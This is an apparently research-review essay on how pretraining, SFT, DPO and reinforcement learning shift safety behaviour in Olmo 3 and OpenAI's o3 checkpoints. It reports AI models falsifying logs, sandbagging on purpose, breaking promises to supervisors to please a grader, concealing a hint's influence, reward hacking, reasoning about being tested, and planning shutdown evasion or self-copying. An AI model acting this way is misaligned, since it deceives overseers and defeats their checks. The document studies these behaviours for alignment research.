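SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the base model. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RLVR lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The final Instruct model was less safe than it had been after SFT on both benchmarks, but the evidence is much stronger for AILuminate. SORRY-Bench has about 440 requests, so the rise from 3.0% to 3.9% is roughly 13 to 17 unsafe answers, which could easily be chance. On AILuminate's 1,200 requests, unsafe answers rose from about 58 to about 118.

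The two SFT rows describe consecutive stages. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Ai2 first trained all the models on the reasoning examples, then trained the Instruct models further on a separate Instruct dataset. The Instruct model therefore began its own SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate fell from 39.0% to 8.9% in the shared round, then to 3.0% in the Instruct round. Someone who compared only the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint would credit the whole fall to the Instruct data.

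The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Part of that gap may come from the written reasoning itself rather than from a difference in training. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the weights were identical. The increase was not statistically significant at the largest size, 8 billion weights.

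The name of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect. For example, the RL-Zero models were all trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model, without SFT or DPO. The base model gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench 39.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 10.3% for the model trained to follow instructions, 25.7% for the code model and 35.1% for the maths model, but raised it to 55.7% for the general chat model.

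### Plans to gain power or avoid shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving objectives, so one might expect it to encourage such behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, using 76 scenarios. In one, an AI organising a climate conference is asked how it would deal with sceptics who might disrupt the event, and is invited to consider steps that people may not notice. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed behaviour such as deception, evading shutdown or making copies of itself.

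| Checkpoint | Responses showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 600 | 31.6% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The decline over later RLVR is the most reliable part of this curve, because it continues across several checkpoints. Between SFT and the final model, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three others. If the training in between had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The same calculation gives about 8% for the rise after DPO, when the behaviour appeared in 18 scenarios and disappeared in eight.

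The peak at step 200 is doubtful. The checkpoints on either side are 8 to 12 points lower, and the highest of many noisy readings usually overstates the true rate. The judges also disagreed most at step 200, where Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with GPT-4o on only 55.3% of responses. Two judges who each flagged 46.1% of responses at random would agree on about 50%. A safer reading is that the rate stayed fairly level from DPO until about step 450 and then fell.

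In the 32B model, the rate of instrumental behaviour fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. The wording of the scenarios can't explain the fall, because every checkpoint answered the same 76, but the length limit might. Alparslan and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write far more than that. If later checkpoints spent longer thinking before they described a plan, the judge would have seen less of the plan. The model may also have become better at recognising tests. Remarks about testing became more common during RLVR, and comparing the rate of instrumental behaviour in transcripts with and without them, scenario by scenario, would show whether the two trends are connected.

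### Following a wrong hint, and hiding it

A training stage can improve one measure of honesty and worsen another. Dhoot planted an incorrect answer in the metadata attached to each of 100 multiple-choice questions, then had Olmo 3 answer every question 20 times at each stage. Dhoot recorded how often the model gave the planted answer and, when it did, how often its reasoning concealed that answer's influence.

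The base model followed the hint about 10% of the time. SFT nearly doubled that rate but lowered concealment to 43% of the cases where the model followed the hint, the lowest figure at any stage. In about half of its transcripts, the SFT model worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and then gave the metadata's answer. After DPO, the model followed hints slightly less often but concealed their influence more than half the time. It would drop a minus sign or redefine a variable so that the hinted answer seemed to follow from the working. RLVR reduced hint-following to its lowest level and barely changed concealment.

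The base model had the highest concealment rate, but that rate is a poor measure of its honesty. Most of its concealing transcripts repeated the question at great length, and others gave no reasoning or put the reasoning after the answer. So part of the apparent improvement during SFT comes from the model learning to produce usable reasoning. The concealment rate also covers only the questions where the model followed the hint, and that set of questions differs between stages. If RLVR taught the model to resist hints it used to follow openly, the concealment rate among the remaining cases could rise even if no answer became less honest.

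A different test of openness gives a more favourable picture of post-training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much a model's explanation of its own behaviour helps an observer predict what it will do. The benefit to the observer generally increased through post-training and was highest after the extended RLVR of the 32B Think model, although the extra round of Instruct SFT reduced it. An explanation can be a good guide to a model's usual behaviour and still leave out a hint that changed a particular answer.

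### Comparisons that combine stages or sizes

Some comparisons cover two stages at once. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) studies how post-training narrows the range of text a model is likely to write. Its measure, the branching factor, is roughly the number of plausible continuations the model has at each point. For OLMo 2, Yang compares the base model with the version after DPO, which had also been through SFT, so the comparison can't show how much each stage contributed to any narrowing.

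The evidence on Olmo 3 also comes from models of different sizes. The figures for unsafe answers and most of the figures for instrumental behaviour come from the 7B model, while those for remarks about testing come from the 32B model. A stage might affect small and large models differently, so researchers can't simply combine these results into one history.

### What changes between two stages

The checkpoint from before DPO is what the developer would have had without DPO, so any reliable difference between it and the checkpoint from after DPO is an effect of that particular DPO run. But the comparison doesn't show what DPO did to the finished model or which part of DPO caused the difference, which is what researchers usually want to know.

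Write S, P and V for the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, each of which turns one set of weights into another, and let B be the rate of some behaviour. The final model is V(P(S(θ_base))). The published checkpoints give the immediate effect of DPO:

B(P(S(θ_base))) − B(S(θ_base))

The effect of DPO on the finished model is

B(V(P(S(θ_base)))) − B(V(S(θ_base)))

The last term describes a model that went straight from SFT to RLVR, and Ai2 has not published one. The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose DPO lowers the rate of a habit from 20% to 5%, and RLVR then raises it to 12%. If the rate would have been 8% after applying RLVR directly to the SFT model, then including DPO raised the finished model's rate from 8% to 12%, even though the rate fell during DPO itself.

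Several things also change at once from one training stage to the next. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists what went into each stage for Olmo 3 7B Think. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO used about 200,000 pairs of responses, and RLVR used about 105,000 prompts with automatic scoring. Between SFT and DPO, the developers changed the training objective, the models that wrote the responses, the amount of data and the starting checkpoint. A change in behaviour after DPO could come from any of these or from a combination.

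Researchers could test each explanation with a different experiment. To isolate the objective, they could continue SFT from the SFT checkpoint on the preferred responses from the DPO pairs. If remarks about testing fell as much as they did under DPO, those responses would be enough to explain the fall without the contrast with rejected ones. To isolate the data, they would keep DPO and change the pairs. Applying the same DPO to several SFT checkpoints would show how much the result depends on the starting point. The starting point can matter a great deal, since random rewards raised scores from some OLMo 2 checkpoints and not from others.

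Even when a behaviour changes greatly after a training stage, its origin can remain unclear. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B tracked information in its prompt. The base model failed 194 of 400 recall questions, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Simple classifiers also read the relevant information from the model's activations more accurately after SFT. The paper leaves open whether SFT created the underlying ability, because SFT may instead have made existing information easier to read and use.

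### Changing one stage and rerunning the rest

The alternative is to change one stage, keep the later stages the same, and compare the finished models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most text about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary data with about 1% of synthetic documents added, which described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

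The team then asked each model questions that described a short scenario with two possible actions, and measured how often it chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the article-based questions, with an average of nearly 3,000 documents per question. The textbook-based questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

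| Pretraining data about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for the base models, all four of which Tice and colleagues then put through identical SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe for Instruct. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article questions, and the model pretrained with added documents about aligned AI did so in 9%. Because post-training was the same, it can't explain the 25-point difference by itself. The pretraining data caused the difference, apart from whatever chance contributed.

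Post-training also changed the models' ranking. The base model with added documents about misaligned AI made the most misaligned choices, but after SFT and DPO it made fewer than the model with ordinary data. One possible reason is that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly is easier to train out of it. Judging the pretraining data by the base models alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the finished models. However, the original difference was only 6 points, and the team trained each model with one seed. The error bars show variation across eight wordings of the questions and don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

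The team also varied when it trained the model on the documents about aligned AI. Spreading them throughout pretraining and midtraining led to 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training, while adding them only in a final billion tokens led to 15.2%. Repeating the experiment with the late addition takes much less compute, since it can start from an existing base model, whereas each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. The documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

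The experiment shows that pretraining data can still affect a model's choices after this particular SFT and DPO. It does not show what would happen after RLVR, which the team left out, or after safety training aimed at the same risks. Most of the safety examples in their post-training were about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and would not directly teach a model how to treat its successor. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well over a long task.

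*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses the same approach on a smaller scale. It varies only the last part of pretraining, using either web text or safety-related text, and then applies identical SFT and DPO with three seeds. The safety version had slightly weaker general abilities, which the paper traces to pretraining because DPO added almost nothing to the gap.

Researchers can extend such experiments to RLVR, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* did with OLMo 2 1B. That study was about detecting training data, but the same procedure would work for safety-relevant behaviour. For example, a researcher could remove remarks about testing from Olmo 3's SFT examples, rerun every later stage and check whether the remarks reappeared during RLVR.

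### Direction of change at each stage

The table distinguishes before-and-after comparisons from experiments that changed one stage and reran the later ones.

| Behaviour | Stage | Direction of change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks about being tested, Olmo 3 32B | Long-context training | Up, from one informal rerun | Before and after; commenter on Bharadwaj and Kirk |
| | SFT | Up | Before and after; Bharadwaj and Kirk |
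| | DPO | Sharply down, or little change | Before and after; Bharadwaj and Kirk, Feng and colleagues |
| | RLVR | Up | Before and after; both studies |
| Unsafe answers, Olmo 3 7B | SFT | Sharply down | Before and after; Latif and colleagues |
| | DPO | Up in both branches | Before and after; Latif and colleagues |
| | RLVR | Down on SORRY-Bench | Before and after; Latif and colleagues |
| Instrumental behaviour, Olmo 3 7B Think | DPO | Probably up | Before and after; Alparslan and colleagues |
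| | RLVR | Down by the end | Before and after; Alparslan and colleagues |
| Following a wrong hint, Olmo 3 | SFT | Up | Before and after; Dhoot |
| | DPO and RLVR | Down | Before and after; Dhoot |
| Concealing the hint, Olmo 3 | SFT | Down, partly because of formatting | Before and after; Dhoot |
| | DPO | Up | Before and after; Dhoot |
| Misaligned choices, 6.9B models | Pretraining, with documents about aligned AI added | Down, and still lower after SFT and DPO | One stage changed, later ones rerun; Tice and colleagues |

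## What have developers seen in checkpoints they did not release?

Outside researchers can't repeat the Olmo 3 comparisons on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in 2025 and has since replaced. Customers could send it prompts but never had its weights and saw only summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI kept some of o3's earlier checkpoints, and its researchers have studied them with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

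The "early" and "late" checkpoints below both come from a period of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and took place before any safety training. The deployed model is the version customers used, which had also been through safety training.

### Reasoning about the grader

In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, uses the word for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model filling in a company's compliance report might write about how someone will score the report, although the task never mentions a score.

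Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in ordinary use, and it can be wrong about what earns a reward. By the end of this training period, o3's reasoning sometimes referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

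The developers ran the checkpoints on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as they intend. The share of transcripts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of its training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming, a broader category that includes such statements, rose on both kinds of test.

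In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. o3 also didn't become significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked, so it had probably just become more inclined to raise the subject. In a test where the model was told it was being evaluated, remarks about evaluation became more common during training when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would.

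Some words also changed meaning during training. The early checkpoint rarely used "watchers" or "scoreboard", but later checkpoints used them more often and increasingly to mean some form of oversight outside the story. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts. A keyword search designed for one checkpoint could therefore undercount metagaming at another.

### Between the late checkpoint and the deployed model

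Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the late checkpoint with the deployed o3. In Log Falsification, the model has recorded values above a required limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies them. In Sandbagging QA, the model learns that if it scores high, it will lose some of its abilities and won't be deployed. The misaligned action is to answer badly on purpose.

| Test | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, deployed o3 | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 |
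|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

An outsider could not have seen either change from the deployed model alone. Its 0.7% rate in Log Falsification would look the same if o3 had never falsified logs during training. In Sandbagging QA, the late checkpoint hardly ever sandbagged, and the rate then rose more than sixfold, to 10.8% in the deployed model. An outsider who saw only the 10.8% could wrongly guess that reinforcement learning had taught o3 to sandbag and that safety training had then reduced the habit. OpenAI has not published results from between the late checkpoint and the deployed model, so outsiders can't tell whether safety training or something else caused the rise.

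Averaging the two tests would also have hidden the problem, because the mean rate of misaligned actions fell from about 48% to 6%, which looks like a clear success.

A model might also answer badly because it interprets the scenario as a request to do so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the deployed o3 sandbagged at least partly because of the consequences for deployment or for its abilities, since the sandbagging persisted across many variations of the test.

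Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, automatic flagging and manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures come from different models, so they don't show that metagaming is more common in one product than the other.

### Did the motive change, or only its expression?

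There are two ways to explain the improvement in Log Falsification. Safety training may have taught o3 to report honestly for the reasons its developers intended. Or o3 may still have been reporting honestly because it expected a grader to check, but have stopped writing this down. Bayes' rule shows why the test results can't settle the question:

new odds = old odds × P(results | motive changed) / P(results | only expression changed)

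Both explanations predict that false logs and written metagaming will become rare, so seeing this happen barely changes the odds between them. Which one is right matters because a model that is honest only when it expects a check may be dishonest when it doesn't.

The researchers also tried steering o3 along directions meant to separate tests from real use, with inconsistent results. In some cases, steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions, which suggests that o3 wasn't relying on a simple distinction between tests and real use.

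### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A more direct way to study a motive is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with o3's checkpoints in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that writes about the grader and then ignores it is metagaming but not reward-seeking. A model can also follow the grader's preferences without mentioning them.

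The team made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses this. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

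The conflict between the two parties is essential. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model trying to serve users might infer that users liked comprehensions too. With opposite preferences, the model can't follow both. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln[r₁ / (1 − r₁)] − ln[r₂ / (1 − r₂)]

where r₁ is how often a style appears in the answers of the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and r₂ is how often it appears in the answers of the other copy. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with its rival. Using the logarithm of the odds makes changes near 0% or 100% easier to compare with changes in the middle.

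Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control. They fine-tuned 36 models for each of four checkpoints, 144 in all, to cover every combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

They also used the method on a test where the model must choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to complete its coding assignment. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

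| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error alone gives 95% intervals of roughly ±7 points for the early gap and ±5 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in Log Falsification.

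The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before the fine-tuning, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to do so. The striking change was the fall to 9% in the copy trained on documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of how the text described the grader.

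### The trend across coding tests

The team measured coding style on 14 evaluations at all four checkpoints. Four of the evaluations were the coding tests it had used to develop the method, and the other ten placed a small coding task inside an ethical conflict. The team scored only the style of the code, not whether the model behaved well.

The gap in the grader's favour trended upwards on average between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase was above 99.9% in all three cases. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

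The individual tests were less consistent. The probability that the gap had grown was above 95% in 27 of the 42 combinations of a test and a rival to the grader. It was below 50% in only one, which paired a test built around ethical dilemmas with the user as the rival. The evidence was weak for all three rivals in the team's most realistic coding exercise, which was one of the four original tests.

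These probabilities account for the randomness of the model's answers but not the variation between fine-tuning runs. The team ran most settings only once. When it repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by only four percentage points, but any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents. Independent documents would probably have produced more variation.

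### Could the method be misleading?

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the later checkpoint appeared more reward-seeking only because it remembered the invented documents better. Its reasoning did mention the documents' contents more often. When they kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew. But on each of the ten added tests this kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison rests on a small and possibly unusual selection. The trend also held when they compared answers of similar length.

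The method worked fairly well on models whose preferences the team already knew. The team trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on the other three tests it wrongly showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader over them. Redwood Research supplied another version that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

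The result changed when the team stated the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of teaching them through documents. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not consistently favour it more than the early one did. Of five further prompt-based tests, two pointed to the early checkpoint, two to the late one, and one was a tie.

Højmark and colleagues think metagaming distorted these results, because a model that reads about a conflict between its grader and its developer may suspect a test. They also found that the late checkpoint followed instructions less reliably in general, which would shrink its gap. Both explanations are plausible. But the researchers argue for trusting the document method partly because it produced the increase they expected, so their expectation isn't independent evidence that the increase is real.

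*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* provides some support with a simpler test, in which a hint about the reward contradicts the instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the deployed o3. This suggests that the tendency rose during reinforcement learning and had fallen by deployment, but the evidence comes from the same model, so it doesn't show that other models would develop the same way.

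### One run, chosen and tested by its developer

All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and another seed might have given a smaller increase. OpenAI says written metagaming has also increased during more recent runs, which makes a fluke less likely, but the post gives no figures for them. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the rise in reward-seeking in only one run.

OpenAI also decided which checkpoints the researchers could study. Four checkpoints are enough to show a general rise, but reward-seeking could have peaked and fallen between them. For their closer analysis of metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used five tests first selected for technical reasons, and they say there is no principled reason to average those five in particular. Some of the researchers work for Apollo rather than OpenAI, but nobody independent of the project has repeated the measurements.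 Outsiders can't fine-tune o3's checkpoints, though they can read the method and apply it to open models.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, cites related findings that Anthropic reported from its own training. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. There was also evidence that another Claude model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its training tasks for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. These results make it less likely that o3 is a special case, although they concern awareness of grading rather than reward-seeking itself. The paper recommends that developers check for reward-seeking throughout training instead of waiting until deployment.

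### Can OLMo stand in for a model like o3?

Remarks about being tested became more common during reinforcement learning in both o3 and Olmo 3, which suggests that the increase isn't peculiar to OpenAI's methods. The percentages aren't comparable, though, because they depend heavily on the scoring rubric, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found for Olmo 3.

The remarks may also have different origins in the two models. Olmo 3's SFT examples already contained such remarks, whereas o3 made more of them during a period with no alignment tasks. Researchers can therefore use Olmo 3 to study how reinforcement learning changes a habit learned from examples, but not to infer reliably whether the habit would have appeared without them.

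An experiment on reward hacking gives a more direct idea of what carries over. Reward hacking is when a model gets its reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic had found that models that learned to reward hack in its own coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes the effect as strong and consistent across Anthropic's evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at the UK's AI Security Institute.

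They chose Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published checkpoints from every stage, so they could start from its base models and add their own training. They trained the models on documents about reward hacking, gave them a short round of SFT, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. The models learned to exploit the scoring in all four Olmo runs. The table shows how often the models then misbehaved, overall and in Frame Colleague, the test that contributed most to the increase.

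| Model | Seed | Overall misalignment score | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

The open models also learned to reward hack, but the wider misalignment was much less consistent. For the 7B model, the increase in misalignment wasn't clearly significant, because a control model that couldn't exploit the scoring also became more misaligned. For the 32B model, training on the documents alone had raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Someone comparing only the original and final models would have attributed the whole increase to reinforcement learning.

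Golechha and colleagues can't determine why their results differ from Anthropic's, because they have neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. Some of the tests that worked for Claude counted confused or garbled answers from smaller models as misaligned, so the team had to replace the judges.

Scale makes such comparisons harder. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3's size, training data or computing budget, so outsiders can't tell which stage of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, if any, corresponds to o3's late checkpoint. A behaviour that never appears in Olmo 3 might need a more capable model or more training. The kind of training matters too, and the RL-Zero checkpoints don't cover agents that work over many steps. Højmark and colleagues warn that their own results come mostly from short programming tasks and may not apply to long ones.

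OLMo's main advantage is that outsiders can rerun its training with changes, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* did. They could also test Olmo 3 for reward-seeking by teaching opposite beliefs to copies of several RLVR checkpoints, with Ai2's leadership in place of OpenAI's. Repeating the full set of 36 copies at four checkpoints, with about 20 million tokens per copy, would take about 3 billion tokens, roughly one two-thousandth of what Ai2 used to pretrain the 32B model.

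If the gap grew, they could change the reward or the training tasks and repeat RLVR to find out what causes the growth. If the gap stayed the same, the result would be weak evidence about o3, because Olmo 3 might be too weak to model its grader clearly or might not use the documents.

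## Can the missing parts of a training history be predicted?

Outsiders can't test checkpoints that a developer keeps private or never saved, but they might be able to calculate what some of them were like. They could forecast, predicting from an early checkpoint what further training will do, or reconstruct, working backward from the final checkpoint. All the successes so far are in forecasting. Reconstruction is harder because many training histories can produce the same model.

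### Selection during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works rather like natural selection, with a model's answers as the population. A behaviour spreads if answers with it earn more reward than answers without it. How fast it spreads depends on how common it was at the start and how much extra reward it brings.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example. The AI company wanted its open-weight model Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer scored 1, declining to answer scored 0.5 and a wrong answer scored 0. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, answering scores 0.2 on average, so training should make it decline more often. If it gets the question right 80% of the time, training should make it decline less often. But the model rarely declined beforehand, and reinforcement learning can only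 reward responses the model produces. Reflection therefore first used SFT on examples in which about two-thirds of the responses declined.

The simplest equation for this kind of selection is

dp/dt = g·p(1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, t is the training step and g now stands for the behaviour's advantage in reward. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when all answers show the behaviour or none do, because selection then has nothing to choose between. The solution is easiest to write with odds:

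pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = e^(gt) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

With g = 0.01, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers reaches 50% after about 460 steps.

### Forecasting 318 runs with one constant

Reflection used a slightly different equation, based on how GRPO works. Suppose that answers with the behaviour earn g standard deviations more than the others. Advantages average zero within a group, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − p)g and the rest have −pg. GRPO pushes each kind of answer in proportion to its advantage and to how often it occurs. The behaviour is therefore pushed up by p(1 − p)g and its absence is pushed down by the same amount, which gives

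dL/dt ≈ 2κηg·p(1 − p)

L is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and κη is a constant for how strongly a training recipe turns advantages into changes. In the simpler equation, L rises by g at every step, however rare the behaviour is. In Reflection's version, L rises about 25 times more slowly when the behaviour occurs in 1% of answers than when it occurs in half of them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also explores such "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the starting model affects what reinforcement learning does next.

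Reflection measured each behaviour's starting rate and advantage at the SFT checkpoint, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused the value for other runs. It predicted how much each part of the reward would improve with a companion equation, in which reward rises faster when rewards within a group vary more. Across 318 post-training runs, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, which accounts for about 62% of the variation. Predictions based only on the model's best result from several attempts had a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for about 21%.

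Reflection also used the same constant to predict whether particular bad habits would become more or less common under different reward functions. It then changed the rewards and filtered the training data to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting and overuse of templates.

The correlation of 0.79 is impressive for an equation with one fitted constant, but it is for gains in reward, not changes in behaviour. The predicted gains could still be the wrong size, and all 318 runs came from one developer. To repeat the forecast, an outsider would need the SFT checkpoint, the reward function and the value of κη, none of which can be determined from the final weights.

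### Traits that spread without earning a reward

A behaviour can spread even if the reward function ignores it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes the average value of a trait:

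change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

For each answer, s measures how strongly it shows the trait, and ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term, the covariance, is positive if the training step tends to raise the probability of answers with more of the trait. The second term measures any change in the same answer's score. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

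Suppose 20% of answers follow a user's hint. A training step makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average and the rest 0.975 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the rate rises from 20% to 22%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, an answer attributed to "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The team varied how often the training hints were right and then tested the models with wrong hints.

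Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, while wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Adding up the covariances from all 100 training steps reproduced the measured change in each condition to within 3.3 percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

The equation also accurately predicted how features changed inside a 2-billion-weight model during 20 steps of maths training. Predicted and measured changes from one step to the next had a correlation of 0.98. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with low reward became weaker. But the initial correlation did not predict how long these changes would last. The features levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's maths continued to improve.

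To calculate ω, the researchers need the checkpoints from before and after each step, so they already have the model whose behaviour they are calculating. The 0.98 is therefore not a forecasting result. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism for this reason, and say forecasting would require further assumptions.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀), where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for answers with and without the trait. If ω₁ − ω₀ stayed at g throughout training, the result would be the simple selection equation. Unlike the Price equation, which holds whatever the training does, the selection equation is accurate only to the extent that g stays constant.

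### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A behaviour's advantage in one training task can also affect how common it becomes in others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reasoning about what the grader will reward.

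A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among n tasks. A trick that works in only one task gets 1/n of the training. A general habit gets the same direct share, plus a fraction c of the effect of training on each of the other tasks, for a total of

[1 + (n − 1)c]/n

When c = 0.1 and there is one task, training reinforces the trick and the habit equally. With 10 tasks, it reinforces the habit 1.9 times as much as the trick, and with 100 tasks, 10.9 times as much. A habit that starts out much rarer than the tricks can therefore overtake them if the training is varied enough.

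The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In each answer, the model either reasons about reward or doesn't, and it can get better at the task either way. In a single task, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it brings better results from the start or if the model improves faster with it. In simulations with many tasks, the rarer reward-seeking was initially, the more varied the training had to be for it to become dominant. This finding depends on reward-seeking bringing better results on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do.

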